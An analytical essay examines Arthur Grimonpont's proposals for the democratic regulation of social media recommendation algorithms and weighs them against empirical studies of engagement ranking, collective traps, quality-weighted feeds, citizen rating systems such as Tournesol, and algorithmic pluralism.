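# Arthur Grimonpont's proposals for the democratic governance and regulation of algorithms

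## Who Arthur Grimonpont is and why he wants laws, not personal discipline

Arthur Grimonpont is a French engineer, consultant and essayist who writes about recommendation algorithms, the programs that select and order the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. He argues that a few companies run these programs to sell advertising and thereby decide what billions of people pay attention to, and that democracies should set the rules instead. He calls this "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, in his book *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes* (Actes Sud, 2022), which was translated into Catalan as *Algoritmocràcia* and published in paperback in August 2025. The publisher's description of the paperback, listed in one bookseller's catalogue as *Algocratie* by Grimonpont, Herrmann and Jancovici (2025), sums up his thesis as "selection by the worst": in the contest for attention, ignorance,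 lies and excess beat knowledge, honesty and nuance by default. Grimonpont has explained his reasoning publicly, above all at a parliamentary hearing in July 2023 and in a newspaper interview in June 2025.

Grimonpont came to the subject from work on climate and food. He co-founded an association that studies how France could feed itself in a world three degrees warmer and short of oil, and in 2023 he was its president. In Ara's interview *We're trapped on social media just because everyone else is using it* (2025), he recalled that the group had put time and money into a long study with a source for every figure, but the platforms' algorithms did not spread it because it did not catch attention at once. By December 2023 he was a project manager at Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press freedom organisation. He spoke for RSF about the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism at the Reuters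 Institute seminar *Exploring RSF's new AI charter for journalism* (2023). RSF and 16 partner organisations had published the charter on 10 November 2023, according to the Serbian journalists' association NUNS. As of June 2025 he was RSF's head of AI and global issues.

### From a glance to a feed

Grimonpont gave the fullest statement of his diagnosis on 4 July 2023, a few days after riots in French cities, at a round table on information and schooling held by the National Assembly's committee on culture and education. The transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur l'information et l'éducation à l'ère du numérique* (2023), lists him as "engineer and essayist". RSF's director general, Christophe Deloire, spoke for RSF.

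A platform holds far more material than anyone could look at, so a program has to choose what to show. The program has no access to what a user values, so it relies on a record of the user's clicks, viewing time, likes and shares, together called engagement. From that record it predicts which items will hold that user's attention and puts them at the top. The user's reactions to those items are added to the record, which shifts the next prediction slightly further in the same direction. Every extra minute the user stays gives the company more time to show advertisements. Grimonpont calls this business the attention economy, in which platforms compete for people's time and sell it to advertisers.

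Grimonpont explained the flaw to the deputies using the example of a road accident. Drivers who pass a crash cannot help looking. An algorithm that analysed their behaviour would infer that they love watching crashes and show them new ones for the rest of the drive. It would measure their attention accurately but wrongly treat it as preference. Nobody needs to intend this result, and Grimonpont told the committee that he did not blame Machiavellian engineers who want to keep hatred alive.

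The example proves that what people pay attention to can differ from what they prefer, but not that it usually does. Engagement includes likes and shares as well as viewing time, and a like is much closer to a considered judgement than turning to look is. The severity of the distortion depends on how a given platform weighs these signals, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

His claims about scale are better supported. He told the committee that five billion people spend two and a half hours a day on social media. He said that on YouTube alone they watch 120,000 years of video daily (roughly a billion hours), and that an algorithm suggests three quarters of it. Two years later he told Ara that the share on TikTok was close to 100%.

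He then presented delayed language in small children, and loneliness and depression in teenagers, as settled effects of the platforms, but he named no study to support this. His main concern was collective harm. He said that programs that select for attention favour sensation, lies and hatred, and also bury what matters under trivia. One of his illustrations of the second point was that the Twitter account of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had less than 3% of the followers of the French account of the football club Paris Saint-Germain. That comparison is weak evidence, because people choose whom to follow, and football would be more popular than climate science even in a feed without an algorithm.

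### Do falsehoods travel six times faster?

In his opening statement, Grimonpont said that disinformation on Twitter tends to spread six times faster than true information, which he credited to a 2019 MIT study. The figure appears to come from *The spread of true and false news online*, which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral of MIT published in *Science* in March 2018. They followed about 126,000 stories that fact-checking organisations had investigated and that some three million people had shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

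So the number is a fair paraphrase of one of their measures, though the year is slightly off. It covers only Twitter stories doubtful enough for a fact-checker to take up, and it includes false stories in general, not just the deliberate kind that "disinformation" suggests. The data end in 2017, long before Twitter changed owners and became X, so they don't show today's rate.

Grimonpont's use of the study has a further difficulty, because Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced the gap mainly to people. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, while human users were more likely to pass on the false ones. For most of the period, Twitter also showed posts in chronological order rather than ranking them by predicted interest. The study is therefore evidence about what people choose to share. It seems plausible that a program trained on people's reactions would inherit their taste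 for the false and novel, but that is an extra inference, and the six-times figure does not measure the effect.

### Why not quit, or teach people to read better?

Grimonpont answers those who broadly accept the diagnosis but think people can protect themselves, either by deleting the apps or by learning to tell good information from bad.

He told the committee that quitting is an interesting step but protects nobody from the collective consequences. Disinformation and radicalisation continue among those who stay. A person who has closed every account still lives under governments elected partly under the influence of other people's feeds, and still shares a climate with those people. The same reasoning applies to pollution, and it holds to the extent that the collective harms are real. It means that quitting alone is not enough, though it gives no reason not to quit.

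He is less consistent on media literacy. At the hearing he called it absolutely indispensable but insufficient on its own. He told Ara that it "doesn't work", because it offers individual solutions to a structural problem, but a sentence later he said such programmes are necessary. He compared asking for a healthy way to use social media to asking how to eat healthily in a burger restaurant, where nobody designed the menu for that. A personalised feed is worse, he said, because the restaurant has taken the menu away and serves only what the customer is addicted to. He added that healthy-eating campaigns have failed, citing the fast-food advertisements that fill our cities. But the number of advertisements doesn't measure what the campaigns achieved. It shows that the fast-food industry has more money, which perhaps supports his argument better.

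He made that point better in parliament, where he described a total asymmetry between a company worth trillions of dollars and a teenager's critical judgement. He said that societies that want less violent crime tend to ban the carrying of guns rather than just urging parents to raise gentler children, and that those that want literacy prohibit child labour and make school compulsory.

The school example also supports the case for education, because compulsory schooling is education required by law. At the same hearing, Nathalie Sonnac, who chaired the advisory council of Clemi, the French body for media education, proposed something similar. She wanted media education in every class from the start of primary school to the end of secondary, with duties for broadcasters written into their contracts with the state, and she wanted the platforms treated as participants, not adversaries. Grimonpont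 did not oppose the teaching, but he and Sonnac disagreed about whether it could keep up with feeds that, by his figures, the average TikTok user watches for an hour and thirty-five minutes a day. Deloire agreed with Grimonpont on this, saying that media education cannot be asked to reverse the course of the Mississippi.

### What students would pay to get everyone off TikTok

Economists normally take use as evidence of benefit, so the fact that people keep using social media is an objection to Grimonpont's claim about how bad they are. He replied in the interview by citing a study from the University of Chicago, which is the best evidence he has.

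He told Ara that the researchers had asked thousands of students how much they would need each month to stop using TikTok, and got about 50 euros. He said that when asked what they would need if their friends left too, the students were instead willing to pay 30 dollars. His account is broadly right, but several details are wrong. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, worked with more than 1,000 students at various American colleges, and only the first author is at Chicago. The sums are for four weeks, and the researchers asked three questions, two of which Grimonpont combined. The paper has since appeared in the American Economic Review, a leading economics journal, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025).

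The students' answers could lead to real payments. Each student named the lowest payment that would make up for four weeks without the app. The experimenter might later draw an offer at random, and the deal went ahead only if the offer was at least the student's price. Because the stated price did not affect the offer, students had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

The researchers first asked about leaving alone, while everybody else stayed. They then asked for a price on the assumption that all other participating students at the same university had also been offered money to leave. Finally they asked about switching off the accounts of all participating students at once, the respondent's included, and here a student could either demand a payment or offer one. Participants learned that the large-scale shutdown would go ahead if two thirds of the students at their university signed up. Active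 users gave these average answers:

| For four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | want $55 | want $47 |
| Leave when the others have also been offered money to leave | want $39 | want $37 |
| Switch off all participants at the university | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay for the collective shutdown of the app.

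Let *u*(1, X) be what a student gets from using the app when a share X of the others use it, and *u*(0, X) what the same student gets from staying off. The standard measure of a free product's worth is *u*(1, X) − *u*(0, X), the loss from leaving while the rest stay. Most earlier work assumed that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it, which sets *u*(0, X) to zero. Bursztyn and colleagues dropped that assumption. If being left out hurts, *u*(0, X) is negative, and the worth of the app's existence, compared with a world where nobody has it, is *u*(1, X) alone. A user is trapped when *u*(1, X) is negative and *u*(0, X) is even lower. With the TikTok averages, the app's existence is worth −$24 and leaving alone costs a further $55, so being the only student off the app is worth about −$79 for the four weeks.

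Grimonpont gave too little attention to the middle row of the table, which shows that the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave the app even when the others had been offered money to leave. He says that people are trapped "just because everyone else is using it", but "just" is too strong, since the app keeps much of its value to the individual when fewer people use it. The same figure still supports his argument for laws. Students who would pay to have everyone leave would, on average, rather stay than leave voluntarily with others, so a boycott would not keep everyone off the app.

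A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more under a ban that removed everyone from TikTok than if they left alone while their friends stayed.

A dislike of big technology companies probably doesn't explain the students' answers by itself, because the researchers ran the same design with navigation apps and the value of those stayed large and positive. The sample is a more serious worry. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were over-represented. People willing to give up an app for a month may like it less than those who refuse. However, participants put the chance of the large Instagram shutdown happening at only about 45%, and those who thought it more likely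 valued the app's existence even lower, so the researchers consider their negative figures conservative.

### From a campus shutdown to a law

Grimonpont concluded in Ara that a trapped user would like a law that made people leave en masse, or at least one that made the platforms safer. The experiment did not test this, because students put a price on a month's pause at their own university and nobody asked them about a law, a regulator or a permanent ban. Their wish for a collective pause does not show that they would support a particular rule. When the researchers asked directly who would prefer to live in a world without the platform, only 33% of TikTok users said yes, although 60% would pay for the pause. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without the platform and 46% would pay for the pause. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues,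 reports these figures and a high correlation between the two kinds of answer, which makes the mismatch in the totals harder to explain.

The authors are cautious about rules. They doubt that broad limits on adults would make sense, because many users benefit and older people may fear missing out less than students do. They would rather target features that make life worse for people outside the platform, such as TikTok's hiding of comments from anyone without an account, and notifications that play on the fear of being left out. They also see a case for a moderate tax on use. Some of them have a stake in a different remedy because they founded Nomo, a company that organises shared time away from social media.

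The trap does not depend on a bad algorithm, which is awkward for Grimonpont's programme. It can arise among perfectly rational users simply because everyone else is on the platform. Even if a platform had an admirable feed, many of its users could still wish it didn't exist. The study therefore supports his case against leaving the matter to individuals much more strongly than it supports any particular reform of ranking.

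He mainly wants the law to change what the companies are paid for. He told the Assemblée nationale that he wanted to subordinate the platforms' business model to the collective interest rather than restrict individual freedoms to suit that model. He favoured a minimum age of fifteen and thought that some networks, which he did not name, were harmful enough to ban. He thought the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation of online services, was well directed but did not go far enough, because it does not address the race for attention. To address it, he proposed obliging platforms to move eventually from advertising to subscriptions. He also proposed publicly run networks and duties to promote quality content.

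He conceded that this would not solve everything, citing Netflix. The concession matters more than he suggested, because Netflix had built its business on subscriptions, and earlier in the same hearing he had quoted Reed Hastings, then its head, boasting that its main competitor was sleep. By Bursztyn and colleagues' reasoning about taxes, charging for use might reduce the number of people who are there only because others are. But a company funded by subscriptions still gains when people are worse off for staying away.

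## Requiring platforms to promote reliable content

Even a platform funded by subscriptions has to decide which posts to show first. When Ara asked Grimonpont in June 2025 which regulations he wanted, he first proposed forcing platforms to amplify quality content. He conceded that this raises the question of what quality is, and suggested that citizens could vote on it or that someone could check how a news organisation works without judging each article.

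The rule would reorder posts without deleting any. Grimonpont had made the same distinction before the Assemblée nationale in 2023, where he called it potentially dangerous to censor particular accounts or pieces of information case by case and argued instead for decentralised democratic control over the flow of information. A deputy, Jean-Claude Raux, quoted his earlier statement that people should decide collectively on the rules of distribution and not on the content. The difference between reordering and deleting is smaller than it sounds, because a post ranked five-thousandth is about as invisible as a deleted one.

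### How much quality should count

An invented example, which is not Grimonpont's, shows what such a rule has to settle. Suppose a platform ranks posts by this formula, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *w*) × engagement + *w* × quality

For example, a sensational post might have a predicted engagement of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2, while a careful report has 0.5 and 0.8. If the platform gives quality a weight of *w* and engagement a weight of 1 − *w*, the post scores 0.9 − 0.7*w* and the report scores 0.5 + 0.3*w*. At *w* = 0, the platform ranks by engagement alone and the post ranks first. The two tie at 0.62 when *w* is 0.4, and the report ranks first at any higher weight.

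A law that only required platforms to take quality into account would allow *w* = 0.1. The scores would then be 0.83 and 0.53, and users would see the same order as before. So the law or a regulator has to set requirements for *w* or for the result it should produce.

The quality scores matter as much as *w*. If the people who set them gave the sensational post 0.6 instead of 0.2, *w* would have to exceed two thirds for the report to rank first. In general, the threshold is the engagement gap divided by the sum of the engagement and quality gaps. Whoever sets the quality scores can therefore cancel the effect of a high *w* without changing it.

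Platforms already choose how much to promote news, without any public vote. According to RSF's 2024 recommendations, *AI and the Right to Information*, Facebook cut the visibility of news sites by 52% and X cut it by 27% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, after decisions by their leaders. This is a good answer to the objection that a quality rule would bring politics into a neutral system, but it doesn't settle who should decide instead.

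### Can citizens recognise quality?

Grimonpont's interviewer at Ara found the idea of a vote frightening, depending on where it took place. Grimonpont replied that people know perfectly well when they are consuming poor content, just as nobody thinks fast food is healthy. Researchers have tested both claims in this reply: that ordinary people can tell good sources from bad, and that they would ask for something better than what they click on.

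Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether the public can judge the quality of news sources in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). In two surveys of about 1,000 Americans each, they asked how familiar people were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted them. The sites included mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that publish fabricated stories. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups on average trusted them more than the partisan or fabricated news sites. With the two parties weighted equally, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

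This is strong evidence that a crowd can sort very good sources from very bad ones, at least in the United States and with a balanced sample, which an open vote would not guarantee. Respondents also tended to distrust sites they had never heard of, which protects people from new fake newspapers but penalises good local ones. The ratings had no consequences, but if votes decided how many people saw an outlet, it would have a reason to organise its readers to vote for it.

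The second claim has weaker support. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed posts to about 800 Twitter users, some from each user's algorithmic feed and some from a chronological one, and asked which they wanted to see. Among political posts, 62% of those selected by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% showed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected, although they liked its posts slightly better overall.

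The researchers then re-sorted the posts by what each user had said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, as Grimonpont would predict. But users also gave lower ratings to posts from the other side, so the re-sorted feeds risked becoming more one-sided. The feeds were also hypothetical, and nobody used one over time. People seem to want less hostile content than their clicks suggest, but no more exposure to opposing views. This is a problem for Grimonpont, who told deputies that separate bubbles make democratic debate impossible.

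### Making a vote hard to capture

Grimonpont told the deputies that some platforms had already tried democratic control successfully, but he named none. Tournesol, a working system run by a Swiss non-profit association, fits his description. Volunteers use it to judge YouTube videos. The philosopher Anne Alombert made a case for citizen-based recommendation in a note for France's digital council. Her starting point in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (Alombert, 2024) is close to Grimonpont's. She doubts that it is reasonable to control how citizens use platforms before trying to limit the platforms' power.

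A Tournesol user picks two videos and rates which should be recommended more widely, on a scale from −10 to 10. A statistical model turns each person's comparisons into scores, puts different people's scores on a common scale, and combines them. *Tournesol* (2021), the project's first description of the system, also let users judge separate quality criteria and decide how much each should count in their own recommendations. A browser extension shows the scores on YouTube.

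Most of the engineering goes into preventing cheating, using defences described in *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022). An account earns full trust if its email address comes from an organisation that doesn't hand out addresses freely, such as the World Health Organization. Trusted users can vouch for others, who receive a fraction of that trust. However many fake accounts a fully trusted user vouches for, the vouches can add no more trust to the whole system than four fully trusted people would have.

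Tournesol also gives voting power to insufficiently trusted accounts, but on each video the extra power they receive together cannot exceed 2 units plus a tenth of the trust already present. If 50 fully trusted users have publicly compared a video, a thousand fake accounts would share 7 votes, against 50 for the trusted users. This limit is very effective against bots, but much less so against a party or a lobby whose real members have real university addresses. The system also gives such people more power than a plumber with a free email account whom nobody has vouched for. A public vote with legal force would need better proof that each voter is one person.

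Tournesol deals with majority bias by using roughly the score that a fifth of the voting power falls below, instead of the average. Suppose 60% of voters give one video 90 and 40% give it −60, while everyone gives another video 25. The first video has the higher average, 30, but Tournesol's rule lowers its score to about −60, so the second ranks higher. A minority with less than a fifth of the voting power still has little effect on a video's score, however much it dislikes the video. The rule also doesn't account for voters' politics, so agreement among the volunteers may only mean that nearly all of them think alike.

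Other systems look directly for agreement between opposing groups, an approach known as bridging. Thorburn (2025) explains in *Algoritmes pont* that these systems measure support within each group and promote whatever does well in several groups. X does this with Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts and publishes a note only if people from both ends of the political spectrum are likely to find it helpful. In an online dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, the method helped produce five demands that over 90% on each side supported.

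Thorburn acknowledges that vague statements rise because people agree on them more easily than on precise ones, and that X shows fewer than 10% of the notes people write because the rest don't reach agreement. Requiring agreement helps limit divisive material, but it is a serious problem for news because agreement measures acceptability more than truth. An accurate report that one side would rather not hear may fail the test, while a harmless story about a rescued dog passes.

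The system is also small. Hoang and colleagues report that by September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made 190,000 comparisons covering 35,000 videos, a tiny part of YouTube. Each video had been compared about eleven times on average. Volunteers mostly rate videos they like, so the system assumes that only 15% of rated videos are worse than a random one, and an unrated video starts out below most rated ones. This puts new creators at a disadvantage until a volunteer finds them. The team tested the method on simulated users and reports that several active members were pleased with it, but neither finding shows that people who follow its recommendations end up better informed.

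### Checking the newsroom and not the article

Grimonpont's other answer, which involves no vote, is to examine how an outlet produces its news. He told Ara that reviewing every piece of content would be impossible and probably undesirable, but that one can check whether an outlet's journalists follow a code of ethics, cross-check facts and protect their sources. He said journalists broadly agree on enough such rules.

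The most developed scheme of this kind is the Journalism Trust Initiative, which Grimonpont's employer, RSF, launched in 2018 with partners including the news agency AFP and the European Broadcasting Union. The European standards body CEN published the initiative's standard in 2019. An outlet answers a long questionnaire about matters such as its ownership, funding, fact-checking and corrections, and publishes its answers. An outside auditor can then check the answers and certify the outlet, but doesn't rule on whether any particular story is true.

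In its 2024 recommendations, published while Grimonpont worked there, RSF proposed giving this kind of standard legal consequences. The largest platforms and search engines, and chatbots that answer questions about the news, would have to give more visibility to sources that qualify as reliable under self-regulation standards "like the Journalism Trust Initiative". They would also have to respect journalistic values and pluralism when they reuse news, and undergo independent evaluation. RSF created the Journalism Trust Initiative, so it has an interest in a law that rewards certification. The word "like" allows for competing standards, and a law would need to allow for them too.

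Voluntary measures have not worked. Deloire of RSF told the Assemblée nationale that the EU's code of practice on disinformation invited platforms to show users indicators of reliability. Twelve platforms could have done so, but only one did, and only partly. The companies knew how to help reliable sources but mostly chose not to, which supports legally requiring them to do it.

The greatest danger of a binding duty is that governments could use it. RSF cites figures for 546 British and American news sites, which get about two thirds of their traffic from search engines and social media. A certificate that raised or lowered an outlet's ranking would therefore be very valuable, as would influence over the people who award it. A government could help friendly media without censoring an article, by changing the list of recognised standards or replacing the auditors. RSF reduces this risk by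 leaving the identification of reliable sources to self-regulation. But it also wanted the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, to work with representatives of the profession to design and apply the standards for how these systems handle journalism. That gives an executive body a large role in deciding what counts as good practice.

Grimonpont is aware that states can abuse this power. He told deputies that the Chinese government strictly controls information to promote the party's values, and that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, carries many educational videos alongside propaganda. He still thought parts of this approach were worth keeping if democracies made platforms' economic interests serve the long-term collective interest. The example weakens his case because the same system promotes both science lessons and propaganda. Democracies would need courts, independent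 auditors and rules that a new government can't quickly rewrite to prevent such abuse, but he did not spell out these safeguards in either place.

Small outlets worry instead about the time and money that a questionnaire and an audit take, since a newspaper with four journalists has less of both than a national broadcaster. RSF says that OpenAI's contracts with large publishers such as Axel Springer risk helping big titles, including tabloids, while smaller ones lose readers. RSF's own proposal could have the same effect unless somebody pays for small outlets' audits.

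It could also hurt people who report the news outside a newsroom. RSF's examples of harm include Dylan Page, a young British news influencer who it says regularly gets more views on TikTok than the BBC and the New York Times combined. His popularity doesn't show that he is wrong, and a rule based on certificates would rank him lower whether or not his reporting is accurate, unless an individual could realistically earn a certificate.

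Another weakness is that certificates belong to outlets, so in the formula above, an outlet's careful report and its most lurid headline get the same quality score. Engagement then decides their order at any *w* below 1. Process standards could push fabricated news down the feed, but certified newspapers would still compete with each other for clicks. Most of what people watch on TikTok isn't journalism, so the standard doesn't cover it. A citizens' vote could, which is a reason to use both methods.

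### Would almost any system be better?

Grimonpont's reply to all these difficulties, as he told Ara, is that the present system is so far from rewarding quality that it would be easy to design a better one. If he is right, a flawed quality score is still worth having.

The best test so far took place during the 2024 American presidential election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. A control group of 2,729 kept the normal ranking, and the rest were randomly assigned one of five alternatives. One alternative, Add News, comes close to the rule Grimonpont wants. It inserted articles matched to each user's interests from 95 credible and politically varied news organisations, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. Experts' ratings determined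 which organisations qualified.

Add News slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.044 standard deviations. It did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news, which was its main purpose. Users also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that negative news is unpleasant, and that the added posts came from accounts users hadn't chosen to follow and may have displaced posts they valued. This result is disappointing for a proposal that assumes people want better information than they get.

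Another alternative tested the bridging idea by replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable. It reduced hostility, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The method that ranked compassionate and thoughtful posts higher and insults and outrage lower reduced hostility more, by 0.042 standard deviations, without clearly worsening users' experience. It relied on automatic judgements of tone rather than votes or certificates.

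Across all five methods, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. In a shorter experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts lower in X feeds for ten days and found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. The effects are real but small, and none of them measures whether people were better informed.

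Earlier experiments were less encouraging. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, and in other tests removed reshared posts or showed less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), also found that the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, which disproves the literal claim that any system would be better. The more modest claim that a well-designed system can be better still holds. Several deliberately designed feeds have done better than existing ones on hostility, but the gains were small and sometimes came with losses on another measure.

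The companies' strongest argument against a quality rule is that it would drive users away. The finding that helps Grimonpont most is that time spent on the platforms barely changed in Stray and colleagues' experiment, which was limited to desktop computers. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit, but 19 more on X. If these results hold on phones, a duty to promote better content would do the platforms very little harm, and X might even benefit.

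The experiment could not show what happens when the rule applies to everyone. The researchers expect larger benefits in that case, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write less aggressively. But publishers would also learn what raises a quality score, and a law would give them all a reason to game it, which the 95 organisations in the study did not have.

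## Letting users choose their feed, building public networks and verifying identity

A single official quality score gives every publisher the same target. If users could choose among many ranking systems, publishers would find it harder to game them all, and no company or regulator would control what everyone sees. Grimonpont backed this idea, known as algorithmic pluralism, when he co-signed *For Algorithmic Pluralism!*, an op-ed published in Le Monde on 25 September 2024.

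The op-ed proposes letting users configure the recommendation and moderation systems of the networks they already use, and letting outside organisations add services to those networks. An association could then supply a feed for Facebook without having to build a rival network. The signatories did not want to replace the companies' economic power with administrative power, which is in tension with Grimonpont's own wish for compulsory quality rules.

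Dozens of people and organisations signed, including the head of the French telecoms regulator Arcep, the association behind Tournesol, and the heads of Radio France and Arte France. Broadcasters have something to gain from feeds that Meta and Google don't control.

### How one network opens to another

The signatories took telecoms as their precedent. European regulators made the former telephone monopolies connect calls to competitors' customers, lease out the copper lines into people's homes and let departing customers keep their numbers. In the op-ed, the signatories asked for similar duties on social networks, including rules on connection fees and a ban on discrimination. They called for both "vertical and horizontal interoperability" without explaining either term.

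Vertical interoperability lets an outside service supply one function of a network, such as ranking. Bluesky, an American network that resembles X, already works this way. Anyone can run a server that reads the network's public posts and sorts them. When a user opens that server's feed, Bluesky sends it a request that identifies the user, and the server returns an ordered list of post identifiers. Bluesky then looks up the posts, removes any that its moderators or the user have blocked, and displays the rest. A user who dislikes a feed can switch to another and keep the same account, posts and contacts.

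Horizontal interoperability connects separate networks. *Lettre commune*, a joint appeal by campaigners for an open internet, describes the aim as letting people leave a platform and still read and answer their contacts from another service. *Musk is not our project here is another one*, by France's digital council (Conseil national du numérique), points to ActivityPub, a working protocol for this that Mastodon and other independent networks use.

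Suppose Alice on one Mastodon server follows Bob on another. Her server requests a copy of each new post from his, displays the copies according to its own rules and sends her replies back. If Bob moves to a third server, his followers transfer automatically, but his old posts stay on the old server.

This would directly address the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among American students, because people could leave a network without losing touch with the friends who stayed. It would help less on TikTok, where people mostly watch strangers.

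The telecoms comparison has limits too. Unlike phone companies, social networks rank what they carry and keep adding features that every connected service would have to support. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, requires big messaging services to connect with competitors. It mentions interoperability for social networks only as a possibility, which the Conseil national du numérique wants to change.

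### Who sees the data, who pays and who moderates

The same council set out the practical options in *Fostering the wealth of networks* (2024). The mildest is to make each network offer several feeds of its own. Browser plug-ins such as Tournesol's rearrange the page on the user's screen, but platforms' terms of service restrict them. Middleware, a program between the network and the user, can take over ranking or moderation. Independent apps can replace the network's own app. The most demanding option, unbundling, would give outside companies access to the network's resources on regulated terms.

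The more an outside service can do, the more data it needs. To rank friends' posts, it has to read posts that those friends did not choose to share with the company running it. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about their users' friends. Through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people. Bluesky avoids much of this problem because its posts are public. On Facebook, the ranking program could run on the user's phone, so that friends' posts never reach the company that wrote the program. The council says that opening networks requires privacy protection and legal oversight of outside services, but it does not specify the rules.

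Outside feeds also have to cover their costs. The council suggests that users could support them with money, volunteered time or exposure to more advertising. A provider that relies on advertising would have the same incentive to hold people's attention as the platform it replaces, so opening the market does not by itself end the attention economy.

A right to connect to a network is of little use unless a regulator can control the access fee, as the op-ed's signatories recognised. In 2023 Reddit began charging outside apps for access, and the developer of the popular app Apollo closed it after estimating the bill at about $20 million a year.

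For moderation, the council imagines small companies selling their services to users across several networks. It notes that X had fewer than 100 moderators for French. Users could benefit from stricter filters, but moderation also protects people who don't see the posts that harm them. A woman who filters out a post containing her home address is no safer if everyone else can still read it. The network therefore has to keep removing illegal material for everyone and let users choose only how the rest is filtered. Horizontal interoperability makes removal harder, because copies of a deleted post may survive on other servers.

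The council also foresaw that users could avoid feeds altogether by talking only to an AI assistant, which would read several networks for them and filter or summarise the discussions. But the council warned that the owners of the dominant networks also develop widely used language models, so they could keep the assistant and the network inside one closed system.

### Would people use the choice?

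A user who chooses a better feed, or quits, still faces the consequences of other people's feeds. Algorithmic pluralism can therefore reduce the collective harms Grimonpont describes only if many users use it and don't mainly choose feeds that favor their own side.

The Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Few figures on its use are public, but an experiment on X gives some indication. When Germain Gauthier and colleagues recruited almost 5,000 American users in 2023, about three quarters were mainly using the algorithmic feed. The chronological feed is one tap away in a neighbouring tab, so difficulty switching can't explain much of that. Presumably some people prefer the algorithm and others never change a default.

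Bluesky offers far more variety. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), by Leonhard Balduf and colleagues, found tens of thousands of custom feeds. This shows that many people will build alternatives if a network lets them, but not that most users read them. Skyfeed, an outside tool, hosted most of the feeds, so a system open to everyone still depended heavily on one supplier.

In their 2020 election experiment, Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarisation from switching users to a chronological feed. The experiment ran for three months with more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, but users also saw less uncivil content and more from politically moderate friends. Their political knowledge did not measurably change.

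Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced unreliable news in the normal feed. The chronological feed therefore probably looked worse by comparison in those results than it would have in an ordinary month.

The later experiment on X did find an effect on opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues report that people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues. People who switched the algorithm off did not move in the opposite direction. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off.

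This is a serious problem for any remedy that relies on users opting out, because a long-standing user's contacts already reflect the old algorithm. It may also help explain why the 2020 experiment, which only switched algorithms off, found so little. Choosing a feed would probably matter most when someone opens an account, before any feed has influenced whom they follow. Neither experiment tested the more ambitious feeds the op-ed's signatories hope for, and sorting posts by date is a poor substitute for them.

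### A public square or a shopping mall

Grimonpont told Ara that a technical solution isn't enough, because the problem is political. He compares social networks, which their owners describe as public squares, to gigantic shopping malls where visitors cannot roam freely and the owner pushes as much advertising at them as will fit. In a real public square, which public authorities maintain, there is no advertising, democratic rights apply, and no single person decides what happens. He had used the image before at the Assemblée nationale, where he said that claiming to enjoy freedom of information on TikTok was like confining freedom of movement to a giant shopping centre.

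The comparison is fair about ownership, but it also reveals a problem with the public network he advocates. A mall can eject a visitor for being offensive, while a public authority has to respect freedom of expression and normally needs a legal reason to exclude someone. A state-run network might therefore struggle to remove lawful abuse that Meta could delete under its own rules. It would also hold records of what citizens read and write.

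Public broadcasting is a possible model, since many European countries fund it collectively while trying to keep ministers out of editorial decisions. Geert Jan Bogaerts makes this comparison on behalf of PublicSpaces, a coalition that wants online services to serve the common good. Protection from political interference depends on the independence of the body in charge, which varies greatly between countries.

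Ara's interviewer objected that Bluesky, though less toxic than X, has not rivaled it. Grimonpont agreed, and said that hundreds of alternatives exist but lose the competition for attention because they aren't designed to win it, so the rules have to change first.

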